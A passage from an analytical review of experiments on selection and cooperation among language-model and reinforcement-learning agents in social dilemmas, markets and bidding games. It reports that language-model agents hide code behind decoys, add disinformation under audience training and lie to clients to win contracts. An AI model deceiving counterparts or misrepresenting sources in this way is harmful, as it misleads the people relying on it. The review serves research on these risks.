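A program can also act as a commitment, because it fixes in advance how its author will respond to each move. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the moves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game described earlier. Each pair of agents played ten matches. Before each match, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and could rewrite its own, so a program bound its author for only one match.

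The experiment used prompts to create three types of agent. All were told to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were also told to avoid deception and harm, while deceptive agents were allowed to mislead their opponents. Plain payoff maximisers received neither instruction.

Such commitments work only if the other side understands them. In a separate test with 239 published strategies, the best model correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. But in actual play, programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied on the history of play, as ordinary reciprocal strategies do.

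One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to simulate its opponent's next move and hide the simulation behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. But it left the decoy out of the program it submitted, so a careful reader could have seen the simulation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types selection would favour. They collected the average payoffs between types in a matrix A and applied the replicator equation, in which the share xᵢ of type i changes at the rate

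xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

The first term in brackets is the type's average payoff in the current population, and the second is the whole population's average payoff. Types with above-average payoffs therefore become more common.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, plain maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like Tit for Tat are easy to program, whereas the Coin Game also requires reasoning about positions on a grid.

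The calculation did not copy any agents or allow new types to appear. The payoffs came from few runs, and where types earn similar amounts, small errors could change which populations appear stable. The labels describe the agents' instructions rather than their behaviour, so a stable population of "deceptive" agents may still cooperate often. Plain maximisers had the goal closest to what selection rewarded, and their success in the Coin Game is not evidence that selection favours departures from planning.

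In another experiment, two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. Like TF1, the evolved strategy with a handshake, such a program might reject a willing partner. But the researchers asked for the rule of cooperating with similar programs, and selection played no part in it.

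### When breaking an agreement pays

None of these studies shows selection producing a commitment that a maximiser able to commit would refuse to make. TF1 is still the closest case, but a planner that wanted its own type to take over might also use TF1's handshake.

The studies also do not show agents keeping an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. Zhu and colleagues' agents could not break an agreement once all had committed, and under a contract the transfers change which action benefits an agent. In the evolutionary models agents can cheat, but honouring agreements spreads only if cheaters lose more than they gain by cheating.

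Those models do imply that a temporary disposition could exist. Each agent's strategy is fixed, so a population that evolved under enforcement would keep honouring agreements after enforcement ended, until fake committers spread. An agent that plans would instead start cheating as soon as it knew enforcement had ended. An experimenter could look for this disposition in learning agents by training them with enforcement, letting them observe that it has been switched off, and counting how many agreements they keep before and after further learning.

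## Selection among language-model agents in cooperation games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner only calculated which of their language-model agents would spread, but other researchers have also run the copying step. These researchers keep the models' weights fixed and copy a strategy or prompt written in ordinary language, or a user's choice of model and of the attitude to give it, whereas population-based training copies trained weights. Selection therefore acts only on behaviours that the models could already produce.

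### Advice passed down in the Donor Game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents using the same model each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round the program pairs them at random, and one agent in each pair decides how much to donate to the other, which receives twice that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round and no two agents meet twice, so a recipient cannot give anything back to its donor. But each donor sees what its recipient last gave, what the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. An agent that gives generously may therefore receive more from others later, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Every agent finishes with 10 units if nobody donates, while the average is 30,720 if everyone always donates everything.

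Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before play begins. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive and six new ones replace the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then adapts those strategies to write its own. The experiment runs for ten generations. The prompt tells agents to maximise their own units and mentions that the better half will survive, but does not give the number of rounds.

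Averaged over five runs per model, cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only weakly with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Results varied widely between runs, and cooperation grew in only three of Claude's five. In the first generation, agents in those three runs donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation grows only if a population starts out generous enough. But even if initial generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would have the three highest initial donations by chance one time in ten. Cooperation rose and then collapsed in several Gemini runs, and it declined slightly in all five GPT-4o runs.

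In a variant, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Average resources rose with Claude, fell with Gemini and changed little with GPT-4o. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters, which wasted resources. Claude's agents punished in 0.06%, so if punishment helped them, it probably worked as a threat.

The Claude agents' generosity was mostly what a far-sighted planner would choose in their company, with some excess. By the tenth generation, one agent's rule was to start by donating 62%, and then to donate a weighted average of the gifts it could see plus 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. It gave much less to a recipient that had donated under 24%. If everyone follows this rule, donations climb to the maximum. An agent maximising its payoff from a single round would donate nothing. A far-sighted maximiser would donate about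 64%, the least that still brings the maximum gift from its next partner, because donating nothing would cut that gift from 89% to 25%. It gains from this as long as the next partner is at least half as rich as it is.

One GPT-4o agent in the tenth generation started with a donation of 6% of its resources and added 7 percentage points if an agent in the chain had donated over half. Among such agents, one that planned ahead would donate very little, because giving away half its resources would hardly increase what it received.

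Vallinder and Hughes warn that they studied one game, tried few prompts and gave every agent in a population the same model. One model's training text may also have contained more about such games than another's. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

### Selection among strategies written in advance

In the Donor Game, the models write strategies, apply them and revise them between generations. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, instead had models write strategies for programs to play. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the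 third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategies into programs.

Populations of 12 agents evolve by the Moran process, as in Knight and colleagues' work, and selection acts on the agents' attitudes. For each match of 1,000 rounds, an agent draws a strategy at random from the 25 written for its attitude, so selection cannot favor the best strategy within a set. An attitude wins a run when it is the only one left. Without selection, its chance of winning would equal its starting share.

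Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running each condition 500 times. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied the procedure to models from four Chinese companies. The table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive agents won under the direct prompt. Each population began with either four agents of each attitude, or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other attitudes. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

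| Model that wrote the strategies | 4 aggressive of 12 | 4 of 12, noise | 8 aggressive of 12 | 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without selection | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
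| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |

Without noise, selection worked against aggression in almost every case. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resemble Tit for Tat, so they earn close to 3 points a round with each other and lose little to an aggressor. Their advantage shrinks when they rarely meet each other. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against each other and 2.09 against cooperative ones, which earned 1.55. With eight aggressive agents among the 12, all three attitudes average about 1.94, and aggressive agents won 66% of the runs, close to their starting share of two-thirds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, aggressive agents in the same mixture average 1.51 and cooperative ones 1.84, and aggressive agents won 36% of the runs.

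Noise favours aggression because it damages reciprocity. Two agents that always cooperate, except for random errors 10% of the time, still average 2.89. Two Tit for Tat players with the same error rate average 2.25, because each error sets off a series of retaliations. The effect was large for Qwen3-Max, whose aggressive strategies never cooperated and won only 1% of runs from an equal start without noise, but 44% with it.

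The other prompts often produced more successful aggressors. When the prompt disguised the game and aggressive agents began as the majority, GLM-5.1's aggressive agents won 70% of runs without noise and 80% with noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive agents, also starting as the majority, won 77% of noisy runs under that prompt and 73% under the prompt that asked for a rewrite. DeepSeek V4 Pro's aggressive agents were the most frequent winners in noisy populations under every prompt, even when all types of agent began in equal numbers.

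### What the attitude labels hide

Zúñiga Bolívar concluded that a cooperative bias persists in newer models, because cooperative agents won most often in ten of 12 combinations of model and prompt. For the Chinese models, they won most often in only six of 12. However, cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate with each other almost all the time, so which of them wins is often nearly random. When Zúñiga Bolívar had another model convert about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code again, the most frequent winner changed in five of the 12 combinations, and the number in which cooperative agents won most often rose from six to nine. The share of runs won by aggressive agents is more informative, and it changed by at most 4 percentage points.

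Even that share needs careful reading, because it classifies strategies by the instruction given to the model rather than by how they behave. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies did better than most partly because they weren't very aggressive. They cooperated with cooperative partners 63% of the time, compared with under 3% for GPT-5.4 Mini's. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 had criticised and rewritten its aggressive strategies, they earned 2.43 a round against each other, so a population they took over would still get most of the gains from cooperation. In a population of GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies from the direct prompt, each would earn only 1.02 a round. Asking a model to improve its strategies made the aggressive ones more competitive in all eight newer models, but the improvement may have come partly from better choices about when to cooperate.

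Coding ability also complicates comparisons between models. In the study of Western models, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so a programming weakness could look like a disposition. For the Chinese models, GPT-5.4 Mini did all the coding, which makes them comparable with each other but not strictly with the Western models. A limited check, which converted a tenth of the strategies again, raised DeepSeek's aggressive share from 9% to 13%, and converting all of them again might have moved it further.

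### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

Tit for Tat works because a player can retaliate against the particular partner that defected, which is impossible in a large group of anonymous agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) tests three such games with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the public goods game, the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, agents that harvest too fast deplete a shared resource. After each round, agents see only how many others cooperated, not which ones.

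Each model wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies per game and turned them into code. A simulated population of 512 users then spread the combinations of model and attitude. After several games, each user looks at one random peer and copies that peer's combination with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection. At β = 1, the main setting, a user copies a peer that did 0.1 better 52.5% of the time and one that did 0.1 worse 47.5% of the time. Such small differences add up over 2,000 generations. Random mutations keep every combination available, so without selection the Collective share would average 50%.

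| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here is the group's total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%). In groups of 64, Selfish agents took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. In the small groups, Collective and Selfish agents often both cooperated. In the common pool game with groups of four, Gemini's agents made up 84% of the population, split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish, and even the Selfish ones preserved the resource.

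A rational planner would also stop contributing in the large groups. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the larger group, one contribution also barely changes the number of cooperators that others see, so it can hardly influence what they do next. Selection and rational planning therefore lead to the same poor outcome, much as in the shared-pool game that Geng and colleagues analysed.

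Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. Some groups of four consist entirely of Collective agents, which then do very well and attract imitators. Chance cannot fully explain the results in the public goods game, since agents that always contribute earn less on average than agents that never do, however chance forms the groups. Having each agent play 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out lucky groupings, also made little difference. Conditional strategies are a more likely explanation, because in a group of four, one agent's defection can make the others stop cooperating.

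### Models that choose every move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had the models choose each move during play. A typical tournament began with 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten standard strategies, one OpenAI agent and one Google agent. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round. The models were told this probability and the payoffs, which were the same as in the strategy-writing studies, and were instructed to maximise their score.

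There were five phases. Between phases, the program multiplied the number of copies of each type by the square of its average score relative to the mean for all types, and rounded to a whole number. No new strategies appeared, except in one tournament where the program kept reintroducing an agent that moved at random.

The clearest result came when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of its moves and grew from two copies to 16. The other eight survivors were copies of a version of Tit for Tat that defects first. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and had died out by the third phase.

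Gemini's behaviour is consistent with maximising its expected points over the whole match. A 25% chance of another round gives a discount factor of 0.25, while cooperation with these payoffs requires at least 0.5. Against Tit for Tat, constant defection earns an expected total of 5.33 points and constant cooperation earns 4. When matches had a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, cooperation was sustainable, and Gemini cooperated in 85% and 77% of its moves, respectively.

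When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, GPT-4o-mini grew from two copies to three, while Gemini stayed at two. A program that guessed its opponent's strategy and played the best reply grew to seven. With a 25% chance, no type gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros read this as a stable balance, but rounding to whole copies hides small differences. A type with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the mean, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below.

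In another tournament, with a 10% chance of ending, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini played each other, the guessing program and a random player. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Gemini went from four copies to six and Claude from four to five, while GPT-4o-mini fell to three.

The models also explained each move. Many of the explanations refer to the length of the game or the opponent's likely strategy, but the reasoning isn't always sound. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected against a forgiving version of Tit for Tat, explaining that the game might soon be over. If Gemini had also defected in the previous round, cooperating from then on would have earned an expected 9.3 points, compared with 5.6 for continuing to defect.

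Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their four main conditions once, so it is unclear how much of any change in numbers was luck. The swing at 75% is too large to dismiss easily, but a gain of one copy may be luck.

### Differences between model families

These studies do not support a fixed ranking of companies by how cooperative their models are. Gemini's agents outperformed GPT-4o's in the Donor Game, but OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in every condition of the evolutionary tournaments. Among the four Western models in the 2026 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most successful aggressors under some prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from Google, did so under the direct prompt.

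Whether a model is Chinese or Western predicts even less. With equal starting numbers, no noise and the direct prompt, aggressive agents won an average of 5% of runs in both groups, with a range of 1% to 9% among the Chinese models and 2% to 14% among the Western ones.

GPT-5.4 Mini can look cooperative or harmful depending on the experiment. Its aggressive strategies had little success in the two-player game, but its Selfish strategies took over 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game when groups had 64 members. The model appears to have followed its instructions in much the same way each time, by writing strategies that almost always defect. The results differ as much because of the game as because of the model, since such strategies do badly against a partner that can retaliate but well in a large group that can't.

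### Selection, reasoning, training or rewriting

Cooperation can rise over generations of language-model agents for several reasons. Selection may have removed the less cooperative agents. The models may have inferred that cooperation would benefit them, or they may already have learned from their training text how people are supposed to play such games. The model may also tend to make strategies more generous when rewriting them, whether or not generosity succeeds.

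In the Donor Game, part of the answer is a matter of arithmetic. Let D be the average share that all 12 agents donate in one generation, Dₛ the average among the six survivors, and Dₙ the average among the six newcomers that join them. If the survivors keep donating the same share, the average changes by

(Dₛ − D) + (Dₙ − Dₛ)/2.

The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of rewriting. Suppose agents donate 50% on average, the survivors among them average 52%, and an equal number of newcomers average 58%. The new average is 55%, and selection accounts for 2 of the 5 points gained. Biologists call this decomposition the Price equation.

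Both terms seem to have mattered. In six generations of the best Claude run, the agents that survived had been more generous than those that didn't, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But Claude's newcomers were frequently more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes raise the possibility that the rewriting is biased. To measure this bias, they propose comparing newcomers' strategies by playing them against a fixed set of partners, because how much an agent donates also depends on whom it meets.

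Some features of the strategies did not come from selection. The Claude rule described earlier includes a clause for increasing donations near the end of the game, but agents never learn when the end is near. The clause therefore had no effect on any score and could not have been selected for.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that the Donor Game design cannot rule out a rewriting bias, which a neutral control would reveal. For this game, the control would have to choose survivors at random and hide their scores from newcomers. Otherwise a newcomer could still favour the highest scorer's advice, and selection would still occur through the model's own reasoning. Comparing newcomers that see real scores with those that see shuffled ones would show how much of the change comes from that reasoning.

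In the strategy-writing studies, the models wrote all the strategies before selection began, which removes the rewriting bias. The starting shares are the result expected without selection. The study of hundreds of agents also varied β, the strength of selection. Stronger selection generally left fewer Collective agents at both group sizes, which is good evidence that selection caused the decline. But the strategies still contain whatever the models had learned or worked out when they wrote them, so these designs explain why one attitude spreads but not why a model writes cooperative strategies well.

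Separating reasoning from earlier training is harder. Willis and colleagues disguised the game as a negotiation, but both models still wrote strategies in the style of game theory. Withholding the rules prevents agents from reasoning about them, but it also rules out most strategic games. Another option is to keep a familiar game and change a detail that alters the best strategy, as the tournaments did by varying the chance that a match would end. Gemini switched to defection when that chance was 75%, as correct reasoning would produce, but textbooks also advise defecting in a nearly one-shot game. GPT-4o-mini had the same information and goal but kept cooperating. Most moves in such short matches are opening moves, so its 96% cooperation rate mainly reflects a habit of starting with cooperation. Selection could not have produced that habit, because the model had it from the first phase and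 the agents that acted on it died out.

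## Selection by a market whose rules the agents are not told

In the Donor Game, the agents knew the rules, so they could have reasoned their way to cooperation without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues removed that possibility by putting language-model agents in a simulated market without telling them how it paid, or even that it existed. The agents answered arithmetic questions, and the program copied the instructions of those that made the most money.

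### How the market works

All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each question. Each run lasted 25 rounds of four steps each and began with 20 agents, each given a reworded version of a short prompt telling it to answer arithmetic questions and submit a number.

1. Answer. Every agent gets the same question, which asks for the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.
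2. Pay. Agents start with a balance of 1,000 units and receive 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but an agent pays 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes.
3. Remove. An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the population.
4. Replace. The program picks a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. The same model then rewrites the parent's prompt "with variation" to create a new agent.

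Selection therefore acts both when agents go bankrupt and when the program picks parents. In the accuracy market, an agent that answers correctly in a fraction *a* of rounds earns an average of 500*a* − 400 per round, so it needs 80% accuracy to break even. In the token market, an agent that writes *t* tokens in a round earns 100 − *t*, so it profits only if it writes fewer than 100. The first agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per round. At those rates, an agent loses a little over 200 units a round in either market and goes bankrupt in its fifth round.

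The neutral control had no payments. In each round, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of the three conditions ten times, using the same ten sets of questions, and the table gives averages over those runs. A founding lineage is all the descendants of one of the original 20 agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round | Founding lineages left |
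|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The two markets produced different populations. Every accuracy-market run ended with answers at least as accurate and at least as long as those of any token-market run. Some evolved prompts in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", while some in the accuracy market told the agent to double-check its calculations.

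### Correlated traits

The token market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, yet accuracy fell by almost three-quarters. Biologists call two traits correlated if they tend to change together because they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. The shared cause here is written working. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent could do long multiplication step by step only in the output that the token market charged for. A prompt that forbade working spread because it made an agent cheaper, and it also made the agent less accurate.

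Average length and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across the experiment's 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as high (0.78) in the neutral control, so selection did not create the link. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found a similar link by comparing many prompts, including some that limited the number of words, letters or reasoning steps. Almost all of the prompts fell on the same curve relating reasoning length to accuracy.

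Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this link, and they warn that other links may be harder to foresee. They cite, among other examples, earlier research in which training models to write insecure code also made them misbehave on unrelated tasks.

The evidence that selection for accuracy also increases length is weaker. Answers in the accuracy market grew from 312 to 443 tokens, but answers in the neutral control also grew, to 383. The difference between the two final lengths was not statistically significant, although the difference in accuracy was. Selection may have favoured prompts that led agents to use their working better, for example by checking it, as well as prompts that led them to write more.

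### Why the neutral control matters

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral control, where nothing favoured accurate agents. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 tests, so it may be due to chance. But ten runs could easily miss a real effect. A plausible cause is that a language model asked to vary a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, and more elaborate prompts lead to longer and more accurate answers.

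Repeated rewriting can move text in a consistent direction without any selection. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 language-model agents, each of which rephrased, continued or took inspiration from the previous agent's version. The texts' length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity often drifted towards particular values regardless of the starting text, and the pull was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. The instruction to rewrite a prompt "with variation" is very open-ended, because it lets the model change the structure and add or remove sentences and constraints.

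Which market seems to have had the larger effect depends on the baseline. Compared with the first round, accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market and fell by 27 in the token market. Compared with the control's last round, final accuracy was 27 points higher in the accuracy market and 57 points lower in the token market. If rewriting does raise accuracy, it accounts for part of the rise in the accuracy market, and selection in the token market more than offset it.

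The control matches the token market better than the accuracy market. It replaced two agents per round, compared with an average of 1.99 in the token market and 0.74 in the accuracy market. Prompts in the accuracy market therefore went through fewer rewrites, so rewriting probably contributed less than 29 points there.

In the control, which had no selection, an average of 13 of the 20 founding lineages died out by chance. The accuracy market lost 15 although it replaced agents less than half as often, so chance alone probably does not explain its losses. The token market replaced agents about as often as the control, but in eight of its ten runs the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. Any quirk of that founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity. The fall in accuracy recurred across runs with different founders, so it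 was not such a quirk.

### What a planner would have done

The agents did not know about the payments, so they could not plan for them. They had no memory of earlier rounds and never learned whether an answer was right or what it had earned. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. An agent that answered without any working was following its prompt, and the market affected only how common such prompts became.

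A planner that knew the token market's rule and wanted to maximise its balance would have shortened its answers more than the evolved agents did. It would submit any number immediately and profit every round. The evolved agents still averaged 160 tokens in the last round, so the average agent was losing 60 units a round. In the accuracy market, the planner would write out its working and check it, much as the evolved agents did. Selection moved both populations towards what a planner would choose, even though none of the agents planned.

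*Economy of Minds* (2026) gives a theoretical result of the same kind for a market in which language-model agents have fixed bids. If payoffs are stable and bounded, agents that bid more than they can expect to earn eventually become insolvent and leave, while useful agents with low bids can build up wealth. A bidder that knew the expected payoff would not overbid in the first place.

Telling a planner about a new payment rule partway through a run would again change its behaviour at once. Agents whose prompts forbid showing working would keep giving short, mostly wrong answers until they went bankrupt and were removed, even if errors now cost 500 units. Giving short answers would in that sense be a disposition. Because the model's weights never changed, it would be stored entirely in the prompt, and a new prompt would remove it.

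This disposition is a style of answering and has little to do with cooperation or aggression. The agents did not communicate, trade or affect one another's payments, and nobody relied on their answers. Pilgrim and colleagues say that cheap, useless answers resemble the selfish behaviour described by Hendrycks, but even under his broad definition, selfish behaviour must leave someone else worse off. The resemblance would be closer if customers paid for answers they couldn't check. The study used only one model, and the researchers chose the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction after a pilot run.

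A similar design could test for cooperation by having agents choose between keeping and sharing something without telling them what either choice earns. Agents might still share because of what the model learned about sharing in training, so this test would also need a neutral control.

### Training on an audience's preferences

Other researchers have linked competitive pressure to more troubling behaviour than short answers, though their experiments did not select among agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that appeal to an audience. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred.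 One method trained the model on the more popular version. The second also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of each version.

The audience selected texts, and the model learned from the winners. No agent replaced another, so this is closer to reward learning within one agent than to selection in a population. Reasoning may also have contributed to the results. The prompts told the model to encourage customers to buy or to get the most likes, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each text. El and Zou also trained it on this reasoning, so the results do not show whether it learned a more appealing style or a better way of working out what the audience wanted.

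The prompts also told the models to stay faithful to the source, but El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the texts and found that harmful content had increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Some of the large relative increases started from a very low base. For example, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% under the first method, from 0.9% of pitches to 1.4%. Those pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.1% of the time, so the extra misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales.

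Success and harm rose together most clearly in social media. With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou counted any number missing from the source article as disinformation, which includes an inflated death toll but could also include a harmless estimate.

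Their summary of the election results pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation. It omits that Qwen gained only 2.4 points from the training that produced this increase. Combining the two models' figures does not exaggerate the effect, since Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. Populist language and misrepresentation increased again, by averages of 19% and 18%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56% of the time. This supports using simulated customers to measure appeal, but El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalise invented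 details.

The study has no equivalent of the neutral control, which here would mean training a model on versions chosen at random. That would show how much of the change comes from training the model on its own writing rather than from the audience's preferences.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. The two bidders each have a private profile of their real abilities, costs and deadlines. In the paper's example, one bidder can meet the client's budget but not the deadline, and the other can meet the deadline but not the budget. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the private profiles and counts the falsehoods.

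After a session, one bidder learns whether it won and what the client thought, reflects on its strategy and rewrites its own instructions once. The table gives results for three of the six models when their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Sessions won, before and after | Turns with a falsehood, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
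| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |

Before any rewriting, each of the six models already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, so competition increased deception that was already there. The size of the gain in contracts is hard to interpret because, before rewriting, the two bidders' win rates add up to only about 8% on average, although the client was instructed to name one of them the winner.

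Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a population using it can resist a few agents using another strategy. Their experiment could not show this, because it had no population and copied no agents. The bidder derived its new strategy from its goal and the client's feedback. In separate runs that explicitly allowed deception, Gemini's reflections recorded a decision to deceive in 80% of turns. A planner whose only goal was to win would probably also lie to a client that could not check its claims.

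It is also unclear whether deception was the best way to win. When advised to compete honestly, Gemini won every session, though agents given this advice still told falsehoods in about 40% of their turns. In scenarios they had not practised on, however, Qwen's bidders won 67% of the time after advice to be honest and 100% after advice to deceive.

Ying and colleagues use "neutral" evolution to mean rewriting without advice about honesty, but the bidder still learns whether it won. A truly neutral control would assign wins and losses at random before the bidders rewrote their instructions. If they lied just as much afterwards, the increase in lying would come from the model's habits when revising a sales strategy, not from learning what wins contracts.

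## Behaviour with unfamiliar partners and with more deliberation

Most experiments so far observed agents in the games they were trained in, often with the same partners, so the results cannot distinguish a disposition from a habit that suits those partners. Distinguishing them requires new partners or changed payoffs, and preferably both. The agents' weights must also stay fixed, because agents that keep learning could acquire new behaviour during the test. Agents with fixed weights can still use any memory they have within a game, so a conditional cooperator can still show that its cooperation depends on its partner's.

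Researchers did pair separately trained agents in Gathering, but they did so to estimate payoffs, not to find out whether the agents' habits persisted.

### Trained agents among strangers

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a suite of tests that keep the map and rules on which the agents trained but replace some of the players with strangers. The first version had more than 80 tests across 21 games for two to 16 players, including variants of Cleanup, Harvest, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. The strangers were also trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for particular behaviours that simple code then combined. For example, one stranger in Cleanup cleans only if other players are cleaning.

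In some tests, the agents under study are the majority and a few strangers join them. In others, they are the minority and may have to learn the strangers' conventions. A third kind of test has no strangers and fills every position with copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. Alger and Weibull's formula for the stable type contains the same quantity, the payoff to an action when everyone takes it.

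Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. Each had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and in most games also a prosocial version, which learned from a reward shared by the group. In the Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial agents did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but with unfamiliar partners they scored much closer to random play. They had encountered only cooperators in training, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them.

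These tests score agents by their income, so this counts as a failure. It is more interesting as evidence about dispositions, because the agents kept cooperating with partners that did not cooperate in return. Concern for the group doesn't fully explain this. With the usual Stag Hunt payoffs, an agent that hunts the stag alone gets nothing and doesn't help its partner, so even a planner that valued the group's reward would stop.

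Prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones overall, but in Cleanup they were the only ones to do significantly better than random. The researchers had also trained selfish agents directly on each test, expecting their scores to be the best achievable, but in Cleanup even these agents did poorly. The unfamiliar partners usually earned more reward alongside prosocial agents.

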